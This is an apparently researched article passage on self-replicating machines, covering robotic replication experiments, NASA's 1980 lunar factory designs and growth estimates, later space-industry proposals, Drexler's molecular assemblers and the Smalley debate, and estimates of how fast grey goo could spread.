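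An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. To fold into a tetrahedron, the bars also needed a ledge to crawl off and an obstacle to lean against. The team adjusted this course over 37 attempts, and after the last adjustment the first success came on the sixth try. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated runs with random movements.

In another experiment, a tetrahedron with a walking stick reached down through a slot and lifted six other bars into a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts after the team had settled on a set-up. The new tetrahedron was one bar short of the original because it lacked a walking stick, which it would have had to pick up separately. Wyder and colleagues claim growth and repair, but they don't present the tetrahedron as a self-copying machine.

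Lipson's group did attempt copying in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The group builds its robots from folding modules, each with two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at each end. Three modules make a robot the group calls a trilobite, and five make a seal. The parent seal crawls to five loose modules in turn, and each one sticks to it. The new modules then fold into a second seal while still attached, and the two robots pull apart with opposing movements.

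Zhang and colleagues also measure where the modules end up:

σ = (original modules in the parent + collected modules in the offspring) ÷ all modules

The seal scores 1 because the parent keeps all five of its modules and the offspring is made entirely of new ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the process to budding instead of cell division. Penrose's columns would score one half, because both pairs contain an old column.

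A person steered the parent robot to each module with commands to step forward, turn left or turn right, and checked by eye whether the magnets had connected. Only the folding and separation followed a program. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each shape. The offspring could move under the operator's commands, but nobody has yet tested whether it can make another robot.

### How much the parts could already do

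The table lists the demonstrations roughly in order of the complexity of the supplied parts, starting with the simplest.

| Demonstration | Each supplied part | Pieces in one copy | What a person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks, 1957 | Shaped block | 2 | Placed the seed and shook the track |
| Moses's arm, 1999–2001 | Snap-together part | At least 16 | Made the parts and helped with assembly |
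| Jacobson's railway, 1958 | Car with instructions, or with sensors and switching gear | 2 | Built the cars and track |
| Six-part robot, 2007 | Simple subsystem | 6 | Prepared the parts and some of the surroundings |
| Johns Hopkins robot, 2003 | Complete controller, tread or gripper | 4 | Set out the parts at known places |
| MIT hooked blocks, 2005 | Robotic block with powered hooks | One chain | Supplied loose blocks |
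| MIT inchworm robot, 2024 | Motorised module with circuitry | 8 | Fed in modules and connected the power |
| Truss Links, 2024 | Motorised bar with battery and magnets | 6 | Controlled every bar |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Rotating cube with microprocessor and full instructions | One stack | Supplied cubes |
| Columbia seal, 2026 | Folding module with motors, battery and microcontroller | 5 | Steered the parent |
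| Xenobots, 2021 | Living frog cell | About 50 | Supplied fresh cells |

Chirikjian's ratio divides the complexity of the whole machine by that of its most complex part. If complexity is a count of components, the ratio can't exceed the number of pieces. The Johns Hopkins robot has four pieces, one of which must contain at least a quarter of the components, so it can't score above four. The MIT inchworm robot can't score above eight. Both limits are below the tens or hundreds that Chirikjian gives for physical replicators.

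A new xenobot could score about 50, although its parts are the most complex in the table. The ratio measures how much assembly the machine does, not how hard the parts are to make. Assembly has been easier to hand over to a machine than making parts, because a designer can put the difficult work into the parts. Penrose put it into the shape of his blocks, Suthakorn and colleagues into finished subsystems, and Zykov and colleagues into the program inside every cube.

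None of these machines adds to the supply of parts. The Columbia experiment starts with one seal and five loose modules and ends with two seals, but there are ten modules throughout. A third seal would need five more, each with its own motors, battery and microcontroller, and neither seal can make any of those components. The parts can also be expensive: materials for a single Truss Link cost more than $200.

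## How was a factory on the Moon meant to copy itself?

A factory on the Moon would have no stock of finished parts, so to copy itself it would have to make every part from lunar soil. In the summer of 1980, four people at a NASA study in California worked out two designs for such a factory.

### Artificial plants and interstellar probes

The idea of a machine that copies itself from raw materials was already more than twenty years old. In 1956 Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would take minerals from sea water, refine them using sunlight, make parts and assemble copies of themselves. When full-grown, they would swim to a factory that broke them up for their metal. NASA's team warned that machines extracting gold would multiply until gold was worth very little, and thought fresh water would be a better product.

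Freeman Dyson imagined a small desert machine that would build itself from the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rock and produce electricity. In lectures in 1970 and 1972, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he argued that such machines belonged in space. They would need no water and could multiply on the Moon or among the asteroids without harming life on Earth. In July 1980 Robert Freitas published a design for an interstellar probe that would copy itself from a 433-ton seed.

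NASA's interest had more to do with cost. At a workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979, one group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough to generate 500 gigawatts. Starting with 100 tons of equipment, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, but the group estimated that a self-replicating one would need less than 20.

Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, spent most of the workshop with this group. That September he told an audience in San Francisco that 100 tons of machinery could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds (about 9 million tons) of aluminium a year. He thought engineers could develop the technology in "a decade or so".

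The summer study, which NASA ran with the American Society for Engineering Education, had 65 participants and cost under $1 million. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that the study's leaders at first avoided full self-replication because the topic was too controversial. In the third week, Frosch visited and insisted that somebody work on it. Rodger Cliff, Richard Laing, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Freitas then left another team to form their own. Freitas edited the study's report and later co-wrote the book, so much of this history comes from a participant.

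### A factory that builds whole factories

Von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had worked out the first design with Wesley Darbro. It uses unit replication, in which one complete factory builds another.

A materials plant mines soil and turns it into sheets, bars, ingots and castings. A parts plant makes these into components and sends them to two depots. One depot supplies a production facility, which makes goods for people, and the other supplies a universal constructor. The constructor's fixed section sorts and loads the parts, and its mobile robots carry them to a new site and assemble a second factory there. The original factory controls both factories until it has copied its instructions into the new one.

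Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro expected a factory to need gigawatts of power. They rejected a nuclear reactor as too heavy and too hard to copy, and assumed a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres. Each factory would therefore also have to make solar arrays for its copies.

To limit growth, each factory would build three copies of itself and then switch to making goods. If every factory built all three copies at once, there would be 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). Building them one after another would give 326 factories after nine rounds. Both plans take the same time if building three copies at once takes three times as long as building one. The second produces about eight times as many factories because each copy can start building as soon as it is finished.

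### A factory that grows outward

The second design, which drew on Freitas's work, uses unit growth. The factory is a disc that spreads outward from its seed, and no single machine copies itself. The factory can also make another seed, much as it would make any other product, and send it elsewhere on the Moon.

The seed's robots spend the first year setting up the site. Some put up a temporary solar array and three radio beacons, which let the other robots find their positions. NASA's team chose beacons partly to avoid relying on computer vision. Mining robots level the site, and five paving robots follow them, each with a pair of mirrored dishes 5.4 metres across. The dishes focus sunlight on the soil and melt it into slabs of basalt, one metre square and three centimetres thick. Each paving robot makes about six slabs a day, so the five need a year to pave a disc 120 metres in diameter.

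Two mining robots, front-end loaders weighing 2.2 tons each, then supply the factory with soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc. The team allowed for a round trip of 40 kilometres, which takes eight hours including time for repairs and other jobs. Each robot brings in nearly two tons of soil per trip and takes waste back to fill the inner edge of the pit. The factory can later pave this ground and expand onto it. Together they move about 4,000 tons of soil in the year the factory takes to make 100 tons of machinery.

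The robots reach the inside of the disc along wedge-shaped corridors, about five metres wide at the original edge. Because the corridors widen outward, they keep the same share of the disc's area as it expands, and the robots can still reach the machines in the middle.

Digging changes the ground, so the mining robots can't rely on beacons and a map. They need a camera on a movable arm and software that can recognise boulders and holes, which the team admitted was beyond the technology of 1980. David Carrier, whose plan for lunar strip mining the team adapted, doubted that a loader could work without a driver. The team disagreed but had no working system to support its view.

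The soil goes next to the chemical plant, which has to turn it into usable elements:

1. Magnets pull out the metallic iron, about 0.5% of the soil by weight.
2. The plant suspends the powdered soil in a liquid and applies a voltage. It adjusts the acidity so that one chosen mineral stays in place while the others drift away.
3. Hydrofluoric acid turns the metals and silicon in the minerals into fluorine compounds. The silicon escapes as a gas and leaves salts of calcium, aluminium, iron, magnesium and titanium.
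4. The plant separates these salts in solution and uses sodium to turn them into pure metals. It then recovers the sodium.

The team limited the factory to 18 elements, because extracting every element that industry uses could have stretched the replication time to centuries.

In the fabrication section, solar furnaces melt aluminium, iron and basalt, and a casting robot makes the moulds from plaster or heat-resistant ceramic. Lasers finish the parts that have to fit closely. Basalt replaces several materials that would be hard to make on the Moon. For example, spun basalt fibre insulates aluminium wire, and the robots drive on tyres of woven basalt. A separate plant makes the electronics.

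Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots fit them together and inspect the results, and mobile robots install the new machines at the edge of the disc or use them for repairs. A roof of solar cells, three or four metres above the ground, covers the disc and grows with it. The chemical, fabrication and assembly sections all have to grow at the same rate, or the slowest would hold back the others.

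The team designed the factory to run without people, but noted that workers on Earth could control the machines by radio, or people could live in the factory and help it replicate.

### Why 100 tons and one year

The team gave several reasons for a seed of 100 tons. That was roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered to the Moon. A much smaller factory would also have been harder to design, because some machines have a minimum weight. A plant for the acid process, for instance, needs to weigh at least a ton, and the two in the seed weigh 1.25 tons each. The figure also lay between Freitas's 433-ton probe seed and other researchers' estimates of 15 to 107 tons for factories that copied only part of themselves. Frosch and others had also already been using the 100-ton figure in public.

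The team chose one year as the replication time for similar reasons. It then estimated how heavy the machines would have to be, and how much power they would use, to make 100 tons of their own components in a year:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1.0 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
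| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, warehouse and transport | 2.1–3.2 | 16–36 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22.0 | produces power |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 | 470–11,500 |

Because 100 tons falls within this range, the team said it had "at least tentatively demonstrated" feasibility, though it stressed that the figures were crude. The estimates show that the design is internally consistent, but they are weak evidence that the factory could copy itself in a year, because the team had assumed that time from the start. If the machinery needed to make 100 tons a year weighed 146 tons, it would take almost a year and a half to copy itself.

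The masses also add up to the printed totals only without the electronics plant, which the team listed in brackets at 3 tons.

Power is a more serious problem at the upper end of the range. A disc 120 metres across receives about 16 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead. With the 15% efficient cells that von Tiesenhausen and Darbro assumed, the roof would produce about 2.4 megawatts, enough for the team's nominal requirement of 1.7 megawatts. To supply the upper figure of 11.5 megawatts, the cells would have to turn more than 70% of the sunlight into electricity. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the chemical plant.

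The estimated computing requirements look much easier to meet now than in 1980. A full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

### The growth table

The team calculated growth in two ways. In ordinary doubling, the seed spends its first year unpacking, and after that every unit builds one copy of itself each year. A unit here means 100 tons of factory, whether it stands alone or forms part of a larger disc. If T is the number of working years and N the number of units:

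T = 1 + log₂ N, or N = 2^(T − 1)

After ten working years there are 2⁹, or 512, units. In the "fast" case, all the existing units work together on the next one, which can then help with the one after it:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This gives 12,367 units after ten working years. The table below shows some of the results, with output in tons a year:

| Working years | Calendar years | Units, ordinary | Units, fast | Output, ordinary | Output, fast |
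|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 9 | 18 | 256 | 4,550 | 25,600 | 455,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 36,865,517 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

The machines work at the same speed in both cases. The difference is the same as between interest paid once a year and interest compounded continuously. At 100% interest, a dollar becomes $2 after a year if the bank pays at the end, but $2.72 if it adds the interest at every moment. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is close to ln N + 0.577, so:

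N ≈ 0.56 × e^T

The fast case therefore multiplies the factory by e, about 2.72, every working year, and doubles it in a little over eight months.

This requires new machinery to start work as soon as the factory makes it. At 12,367 units, the factory would have to add another 100 tons to itself every 43 minutes. In ordinary doubling, by contrast, a new unit takes a year to build and contributes nothing until it is finished. A real factory would probably fall somewhere between the two, depending on how long it took to turn soil into a working machine.

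The formula for the fast case also starts the factory too early. It has the second unit finished after one and a half years, but the seed needs one year to unpack and another to build 100 tons. Correcting this delays the later figures by about a year and reduces the total after ten working years from 12,367 units to roughly 4,550.

The study's most striking claim is that the factory would produce more than 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, which the text compares to the whole industrial output of humanity. This assumes the fast case, for which the table gives a slightly lower figure of 3.7 billion tons. With ordinary doubling, output would be 13 million tons after 18 years and would take about 26 working years to reach the higher figure.

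These are working years, a detail missing from the text, and each takes two calendar years in the table, probably because the factory runs on sunlight and the lunar night lasts about two weeks. Eighteen working years are therefore 36 calendar years. After 18 calendar years, output would be 455,000 tons a year in the fast case and 25,600 in the ordinary one.

The printed formula for output, P = 100 log₂ N, is also wrong. It gives 900 tons a year for 512 units, while the table gives 51,200. The table correctly uses P = 100N, since each unit in the design makes 100 tons a year.

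### From a laboratory robot to a lunar factory

The team proposed to develop the factory on Earth in four phases, with cruder supplies in the later ones. Phase A would use finished parts and end with the Fertility Test. In Phase B, the robot would also assemble useful products. In Phase C it would get only metal stock, and in Phase D only ores and soil.

NASA's *Realization*, the part of the study on carrying out the plan, describes the first demonstration. A robot takes components from a depot, builds the base, computer and arms of a second robot, and plugs it in. It then copies its own software onto a blank diskette, puts the diskette into the new robot and presses the start button. The team could have connected the computers by cable, but it wanted onlookers to see separate offspring rather than one machine getting bigger.

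The second robot would build a third. In a later version, each robot would build two, making seven in all by the second generation. They would then take one another apart by following their instructions in reverse, so that the demonstration could be repeated. The team therefore wanted the parts bolted together rather than glued or welded.

The team estimated that the demonstration would cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars, over about five years. The 2003 Johns Hopkins robot carried out the assembly part of Phase A, building a copy of itself from four large pieces, but the copy's controller came ready-made.

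The full plan covered 20 years. NASA's *Conclusions and Recommendations* urged the agency to start the laboratory demonstration at once, pay for more research on lunar materials and automated factories, and have a factory working on the Moon early in the 21st century. The team also asked for studies of the political, military and economic consequences. It considered lunar soil and the known ways of processing it "probably sufficient" for a self-replicating factory, but said a final design should wait for the results of the demonstration.

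NASA did not fund the plan. Frosch left when the presidential administration changed in 1981, before the team's chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), was published. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the new leadership turned the plan down, probably encouraged by people within the agency. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for further research, but nothing seems to have come of it. Charles Rosen, a robotics researcher who had called the team's work important, tried without success to interest the National Science Foundation. By June 1983 Frosch knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

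People at NASA resisted the idea for practical reasons as well as out of caution. George Friedman, an engineer who favoured self-replication, recalled discussing it with the head of robotics at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the director of a university robotics laboratory. They told him that it was too difficult, would take too long and was unnecessary for the scientific missions they were planning. The last point was reasonable, since a probe that photographs Saturn doesn't need a factory, and NASA had no approved project that called for millions of tons of equipment on the Moon.

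### O'Neill's partly self-replicating factories

The physicist Gerard O'Neill wanted to build large settlements and solar power satellites in space from lunar material, and he would accept machines that copied only part of themselves. He proposed making the heavy, repetitive parts on the Moon and sending the complex, lightweight ones from Earth.

O'Neill's early plans relied on people. A 1977 proposal called for a lunar base of up to 1,000 tons, which 25 people would set up in four months. Between 1978 and 1980, participants in workshops at his Space Studies Institute looked for the smallest useful factory. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they arrived at a mass of 15 to 107 tons, a doubling time of 90 days and a cost well below $10 billion. NASA's team used that mass range as a comparison. O'Neill compared the cost to that of the $7 billion Alaska pipeline.

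The workshops rejected full autonomy as uneconomical and unnecessary. People on Earth could do many of the jobs over radio and video links, although the workshops thought the factory would still need a human repairman in space, because no machine could deal with every possible breakdown. O'Neill's plan had the advantage over NASA's that it didn't depend on robots nobody knew how to build. But as the factory grew, it would need more parts from Earth and more operators.

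By 1990 O'Neill was even more optimistic. He described a seed of less than 50 tons that would double seven times, to 128 times its original size, and then process 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. He thought the doubling time could be as short as two months, and expected pilot plants by 2000 and a full-scale system between 2002 and 2005. None of this happened. The institute's board approved a "Quest for Self-Replicating Systems" as a worthwhile project, but by 2003 it had found no research proposal that met its funding criteria.

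### Starting with cruder machines

Philip Metzger, then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and three colleagues returned to the problem in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). They proposed starting with machines that could make only some of their own parts. Each generation would make a larger share of the next one's parts, until the industry no longer needed imports from Earth. Operators on Earth would control the first machines, and later generations would gradually become autonomous.

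In their model, 12 tons of equipment delivered to the Moon over about 20 years grows to 156 tons, including 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tons of deliveries, the total can reach 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. The first case multiplies the imported mass by 13 and the second by almost 1,000, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast the machines can work. Nobody has run such machines on the Moon, so the model can't establish that speed. Like the 1980 study, it is only a calculation, but its gradual approach doesn't require the first shipment to contain a complete self-replicating factory.

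### Printing a motor

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, went on to build and test components for a lunar replicator that he wanted to base on 3D printers, work he described in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016). RepRap could already print its own plastic parts, but not its motors or electronics. Ellery argued that a printer able to make motors could make most other machines, because lathes, milling machines, pumps, drills and rovers all depend on motors.

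Ellery's case for self-replication rests on launch costs. He assumes that delivering a kilogram to the Moon costs $2 million, so a one-ton seed costs $2 billion. If the seed grows into a million copies, the launch cost falls to $2 per kilogram of machinery. Reaching a million copies would take fewer than 13 generations with two offspring per machine. This figure leaves out the cost of developing the seed and supervising it from Earth. Ellery wants to minimize supervision because people couldn't keep up with a rapidly growing population of machines.

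His group tried several motors:

- The first had printed plastic parts and wires of a metal alloy that shortens when heated. The printed layers were so coarse that friction hampered it.
- The second used the same principle with aluminium and steel parts. It turned with good force but managed only about one revolution a second, because the wires had to heat up and cool down each time.
- The group dropped a third design, which relied on quartz "fingers" that bend under a voltage, because quartz is too brittle.
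- The fourth was a conventional electric motor, whose core consists of thin layers of steel with insulation between them.

The group printed the steel layers of this last core with gaps for plastic insulation. To save money, it printed them as one piece, joined by small struts, which will let stray currents flow between the layers and waste energy. Finishing the motor still meant winding wire around a plastic bobbin, fitting it over the core and putting the pieces together.

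Electronics were a bigger obstacle. Ellery notes that a modern chip factory costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes, which rules it out as part of a small replicator. He therefore considered older technologies, including mechanical computers, relays and vacuum tubes. Vacuum tubes had the added advantage of working on the same principle as the electron gun used in one method of printing metal. His group had not yet printed any working circuits.

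Ellery's experiments support the claim that a printer may be able to make some parts of a motor, which is narrower than his conclusion that self-replicating machines were "within reach". The experiments used a commercial laser printer and ordinary materials on Earth, so they didn't test whether a factory could obtain the steel and plastic from lunar soil. He had hoped to build on NASA's Resource Prospector, a rover mission planned for 2020 that would have extracted water and oxygen on the Moon, but NASA cancelled it in 2018.

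## Could molecular machines build copies of themselves?

The lunar factory needed a different process for almost every material. K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed a molecular assembler in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It would instead make every part by the same method, holding a reactive molecule in exactly the right place and letting it bond there.

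Such a machine would have to copy itself to be of much use. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build a one-gram object. Chemists avoid this problem because vast numbers of molecules react at once in a flask. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives two ways for positioning arms to catch up, which are for somebody to build an enormous array of them or for the arms to build one another.

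### The 1986 design

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's description of an assembler, a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads instructions from a tape, a long molecule whose bumps work like the holes in punched paper. The device controls where the arm moves and when it changes the molecular tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. The arm presses each piece against the unfinished structure, and a chemical reaction bonds it on contact. As in von Neumann's design, the tape describes the rest of the machine, and the machine has to copy the tape directly.

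If the arm places atoms one at a time, the copying time is simple to estimate:

copying time = number of atoms in the machine ÷ atoms placed per second

Drexler estimated that a basic assembler would contain a million atoms, each extra arm about another million, and a simple computer 100 million. The total came to less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, close to the time a fast-growing bacterium takes. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would become more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that the replicators would together weigh a ton in less than a day.

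The estimate depends on a rate of a million atoms a second, which Drexler expected because the machine would be small. A short arm has less distance to cover. If its tip travels at one centimetre per second and each movement is 10 nanometres long, it makes a million movements a second. A small machine also contains fewer atoms. Making a single-armed machine ten times larger in every dimension multiplies the number of atoms by a thousand and cuts the arm's rate to a tenth, so copying takes 10,000 times as long.

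Drexler also pointed out that some enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, process almost a million molecules a second. This shows that individual reactions can be fast enough, but it is weaker evidence that the arm could work at that speed. An enzyme repeats one reaction on molecules that drift into it, while the arm must aim at a different place each time and keep changing tools. At one atom a second, the billion-atom machine would need 32 years to copy itself.

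### The design in *Nanosystems*

Drexler gave a more detailed and more cautious design in *Nanosystems* (1992), which he based on his doctoral thesis. This "minimal" assembler has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and it would fit in a cube 100 nanometres across. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it works as follows:

1. The assembler floats in a liquid containing several kinds of feedstock molecule, which chemists have made by ordinary methods. One end of each molecule can become reactive, and the other end is a "handle" of several dozen atoms.
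2. Receptors in the assembler's wall recognise particular handles, bind them and rotate to carry the molecules inside. The interior contains helium, which doesn't react with anything.
3. Manipulators push the molecules against one another to make highly reactive tools, which would not survive in the liquid outside.
4. The tools add atoms to the workpiece or pull atoms off it.
5. A pump expels the used handles, which take up more room than the product.

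The assembler would carry out about 200 operations a second and build something as complex as itself in about a day. That agrees with the simple formula, since placing 20 million atoms at 200 a second takes 28 hours. The assembler is much smaller than the 1986 design but works 5,000 times more slowly.

Drexler thought this assembler could tolerate one error in every 100 million operations. If each operation places one atom, a copy would contain 0.2 errors on average, and about four copies in five would contain none.

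Drexler described a way to manufacture the parts of an assembler, but not how to complete the last step of replication. He gave no method for separating the finished copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's protected interior.

### Sending the instructions from outside

The computer accounted for about two-thirds of the atoms in Drexler's 1986 estimate. Ralph Merkle, co-author of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, developed a "broadcast architecture" that leaves the computer out of the replicating machine. One large computer instead sends instructions to any number of small constructors, which carry them out without storing them. In von Neumann's terms, the description and the machinery for copying it stay outside the constructor, so only the constructor has to be duplicated.

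*Nanosystems* had already described a way to send the signals by changing the pressure of the liquid. Each assembler contains 20 classes of piston, and each class moves at a different pressure. In one version the first class responds at 10 atmospheres, the second at 20, and so on up to 200. The pistons work ratchets that lengthen or shorten the struts of the arm. Every assembler in the liquid receives the same pulses and makes the same movements. Taking the pressure from a low threshold to a high one and back also moves all the pistons with thresholds in between, so the programmer has to allow for unwanted movements.

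*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* claims three advantages for broadcasting instructions: the replicating part becomes smaller and simpler, an operator can quickly switch it to making something else, and it is "inherently safe" because it can't work on its own. The book compares the arrangement to a cell, where the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million protein-building ribosomes. Unlike a cell, which copies its nucleus when it divides, Merkle's constructors never copy the computer.

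A broadcast replicator is therefore an assisted one. In a related proposal, exponential assembly, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces would assemble more arms, doubling their number each round until both surfaces were full. The components would come from outside, as well as the power and control signals.

Broadcasting also has a drawback that the book's list leaves out. An arm that drops its part still receives the same next instruction as all the others. The designer must either make such mistakes extremely rare or give each constructor some way to detect them, which brings back part of the complexity that broadcasting removed.

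### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, molecules in which carbon atoms form a closed cage. He was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the subject. In September 2001 he published his objections in a Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*.

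Smalley argued that the bond between two atoms depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby. In an ordinary reaction, between five and 15 atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. To control the reaction fully, an assembler would need a separate arm for each atom. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the arm holding it, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right place. He called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

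Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal the same year. In a 2003 open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. Chemical & Engineering News printed the letter that December, followed by three more, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). The two men disagreed on four points.

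**The number of fingers.** Drexler wrote that his assembler would position whole reactive molecules and would not need to hold each atom, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that larger pieces made the problem worse, since each brings more atoms that could go astray. Drexler had the better argument on this point. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip is sharp enough to detect and move single atoms.

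Drexler didn't separately discuss in the letters how a tool would release the molecular fragment it carries, but an illustration printed with them shows one example. The tool pushes a reactive carbon fragment into a strained double bond on the workpiece. It then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds between the fragment and the tool, and pulls away to break the other. The fragment stays behind because its new bonds are stronger than its remaining bond to the tool. Whether real tools would behave like this depends on the reaction, and Smalley gave no reason why all such reactions must fail.

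Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need fingers. Smalley agreed that an assembler using enzymes could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes work in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals. He said an assembler using something like an enzyme without water would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain that chemistry.

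Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a solvent, would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could imitate the other effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most side reactions. He expected millions of reactions a second, as reliable as a computer's switches, and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

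Smalley made his strongest argument in his last letter. He accepted that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. In such cases, Drexler advised changing the conditions or choosing a different product. Smalley thought the combinations that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list", much too short to build an assembler, let alone one that could copy itself. He argued that anything better would need an enzyme-like tool to guide the atoms, and therefore a liquid.

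Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of frightening children. He had recently read essays on nanotechnology by 30 school students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

### What each side conceded

Neither man said he had changed his mind, but their disagreement had narrowed. Drexler agreed that an assembler with a finger for every atom was impossible. He also accepted that some reactions would give the wrong product, and that a factory would have to be developed in several stages, starting with molecular machines that work in solution. Smalley apologised for any misrepresentation and agreed that enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry. He had originally based his claim of impossibility on an argument about fingers, but he ended by predicting how many reactions would work.

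Freitas and Merkle thought the ribosome refuted even the weaker claim, because it follows coded instructions and builds exact molecules. It does show that a molecular machine can do this. But a ribosome makes flexible chains in water from about 20 standard units, so it is poor evidence that an arm could build stiff, diamond-like machinery in helium. The ribosome also depends on the rest of the cell to make those units and supply energy.

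An experiment could settle much of this. A probe with a small set of reusable tips would have to build a stiff three-dimensional structure of several hundred atoms, while researchers recorded how often each step failed. Building one such structure would show that the method works. To support self-replication, the same tips would also have to make new tips and moving parts, at close to the error rate Drexler assumed. Smalley would have been right if chemists tried a wide range of tips and only a handful of reactions worked.

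Freitas and Merkle guessed in 2004 that the first assembler or molecular factory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They took the 45 years between Penrose's hand-shaken blocks and the first automatic replicating robot, and added the same interval to the early 1970s, when researchers first assembled amoebas by hand. A single interval is weak evidence for a trend, and no assembler had appeared by the end of 2019.

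### The National Research Council's review

The US Congress asked for an official judgement on a related question, whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules meet through random motion and settle into a stable pattern. A National Research Council committee, whose report was published as *A Matter of Size* (2006), held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider more elaborate molecular manufacturing as well.

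It found that self-assembly was already used to make materials and simple devices, but that errors would limit it. Each joint between two parts has some chance of forming incorrectly, and simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes, so hardly any copies of a sufficiently complex object would come out right. The main attraction of Drexler's approach is that it reduces these errors by restricting how the parts can move.

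The committee didn't side with either man on that approach. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the basic steps. A computer model could show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which people later achieved, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would reach.

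The committee recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory. It wanted them to identify the basic steps that mattered most and test those first, preferably in studies whose results would be useful in themselves.

The report also weakened Smalley's argument about water. The committee cited enzymes that work at high temperatures and pressures, and noted that the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in ordinary watery surroundings. It said many biotechnologists expected modified biological machinery to form the basis of future manufacturing. That expectation is closer to the gradual route Drexler described in his second letter than to the dry factory at the end of it.

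### Grey goo

Drexler himself gave the first warning about escaped assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* he imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The danger became known as grey goo, though he noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. He thought a simple laboratory accident might start such a disaster.

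Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made the first attempt to work out how fast this could happen. He assumed a replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds. With unlimited food and no other obstacles, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. He then considered what would slow them down:

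- **Distance.** Replicators carried by the wind at 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to cover the Earth from one place. Somebody who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to about six hours.
- **Materials.** The published designs for diamond-like machines contain far more sulphur than living things do. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a different design might need less.
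- **Energy.** Living matter contains both carbon and fuel. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so the replicators could not eat the planet itself.
- **Heat.** Chemical work on this scale would warm the Earth, and the replicators would have to slow down or cook their food supply.

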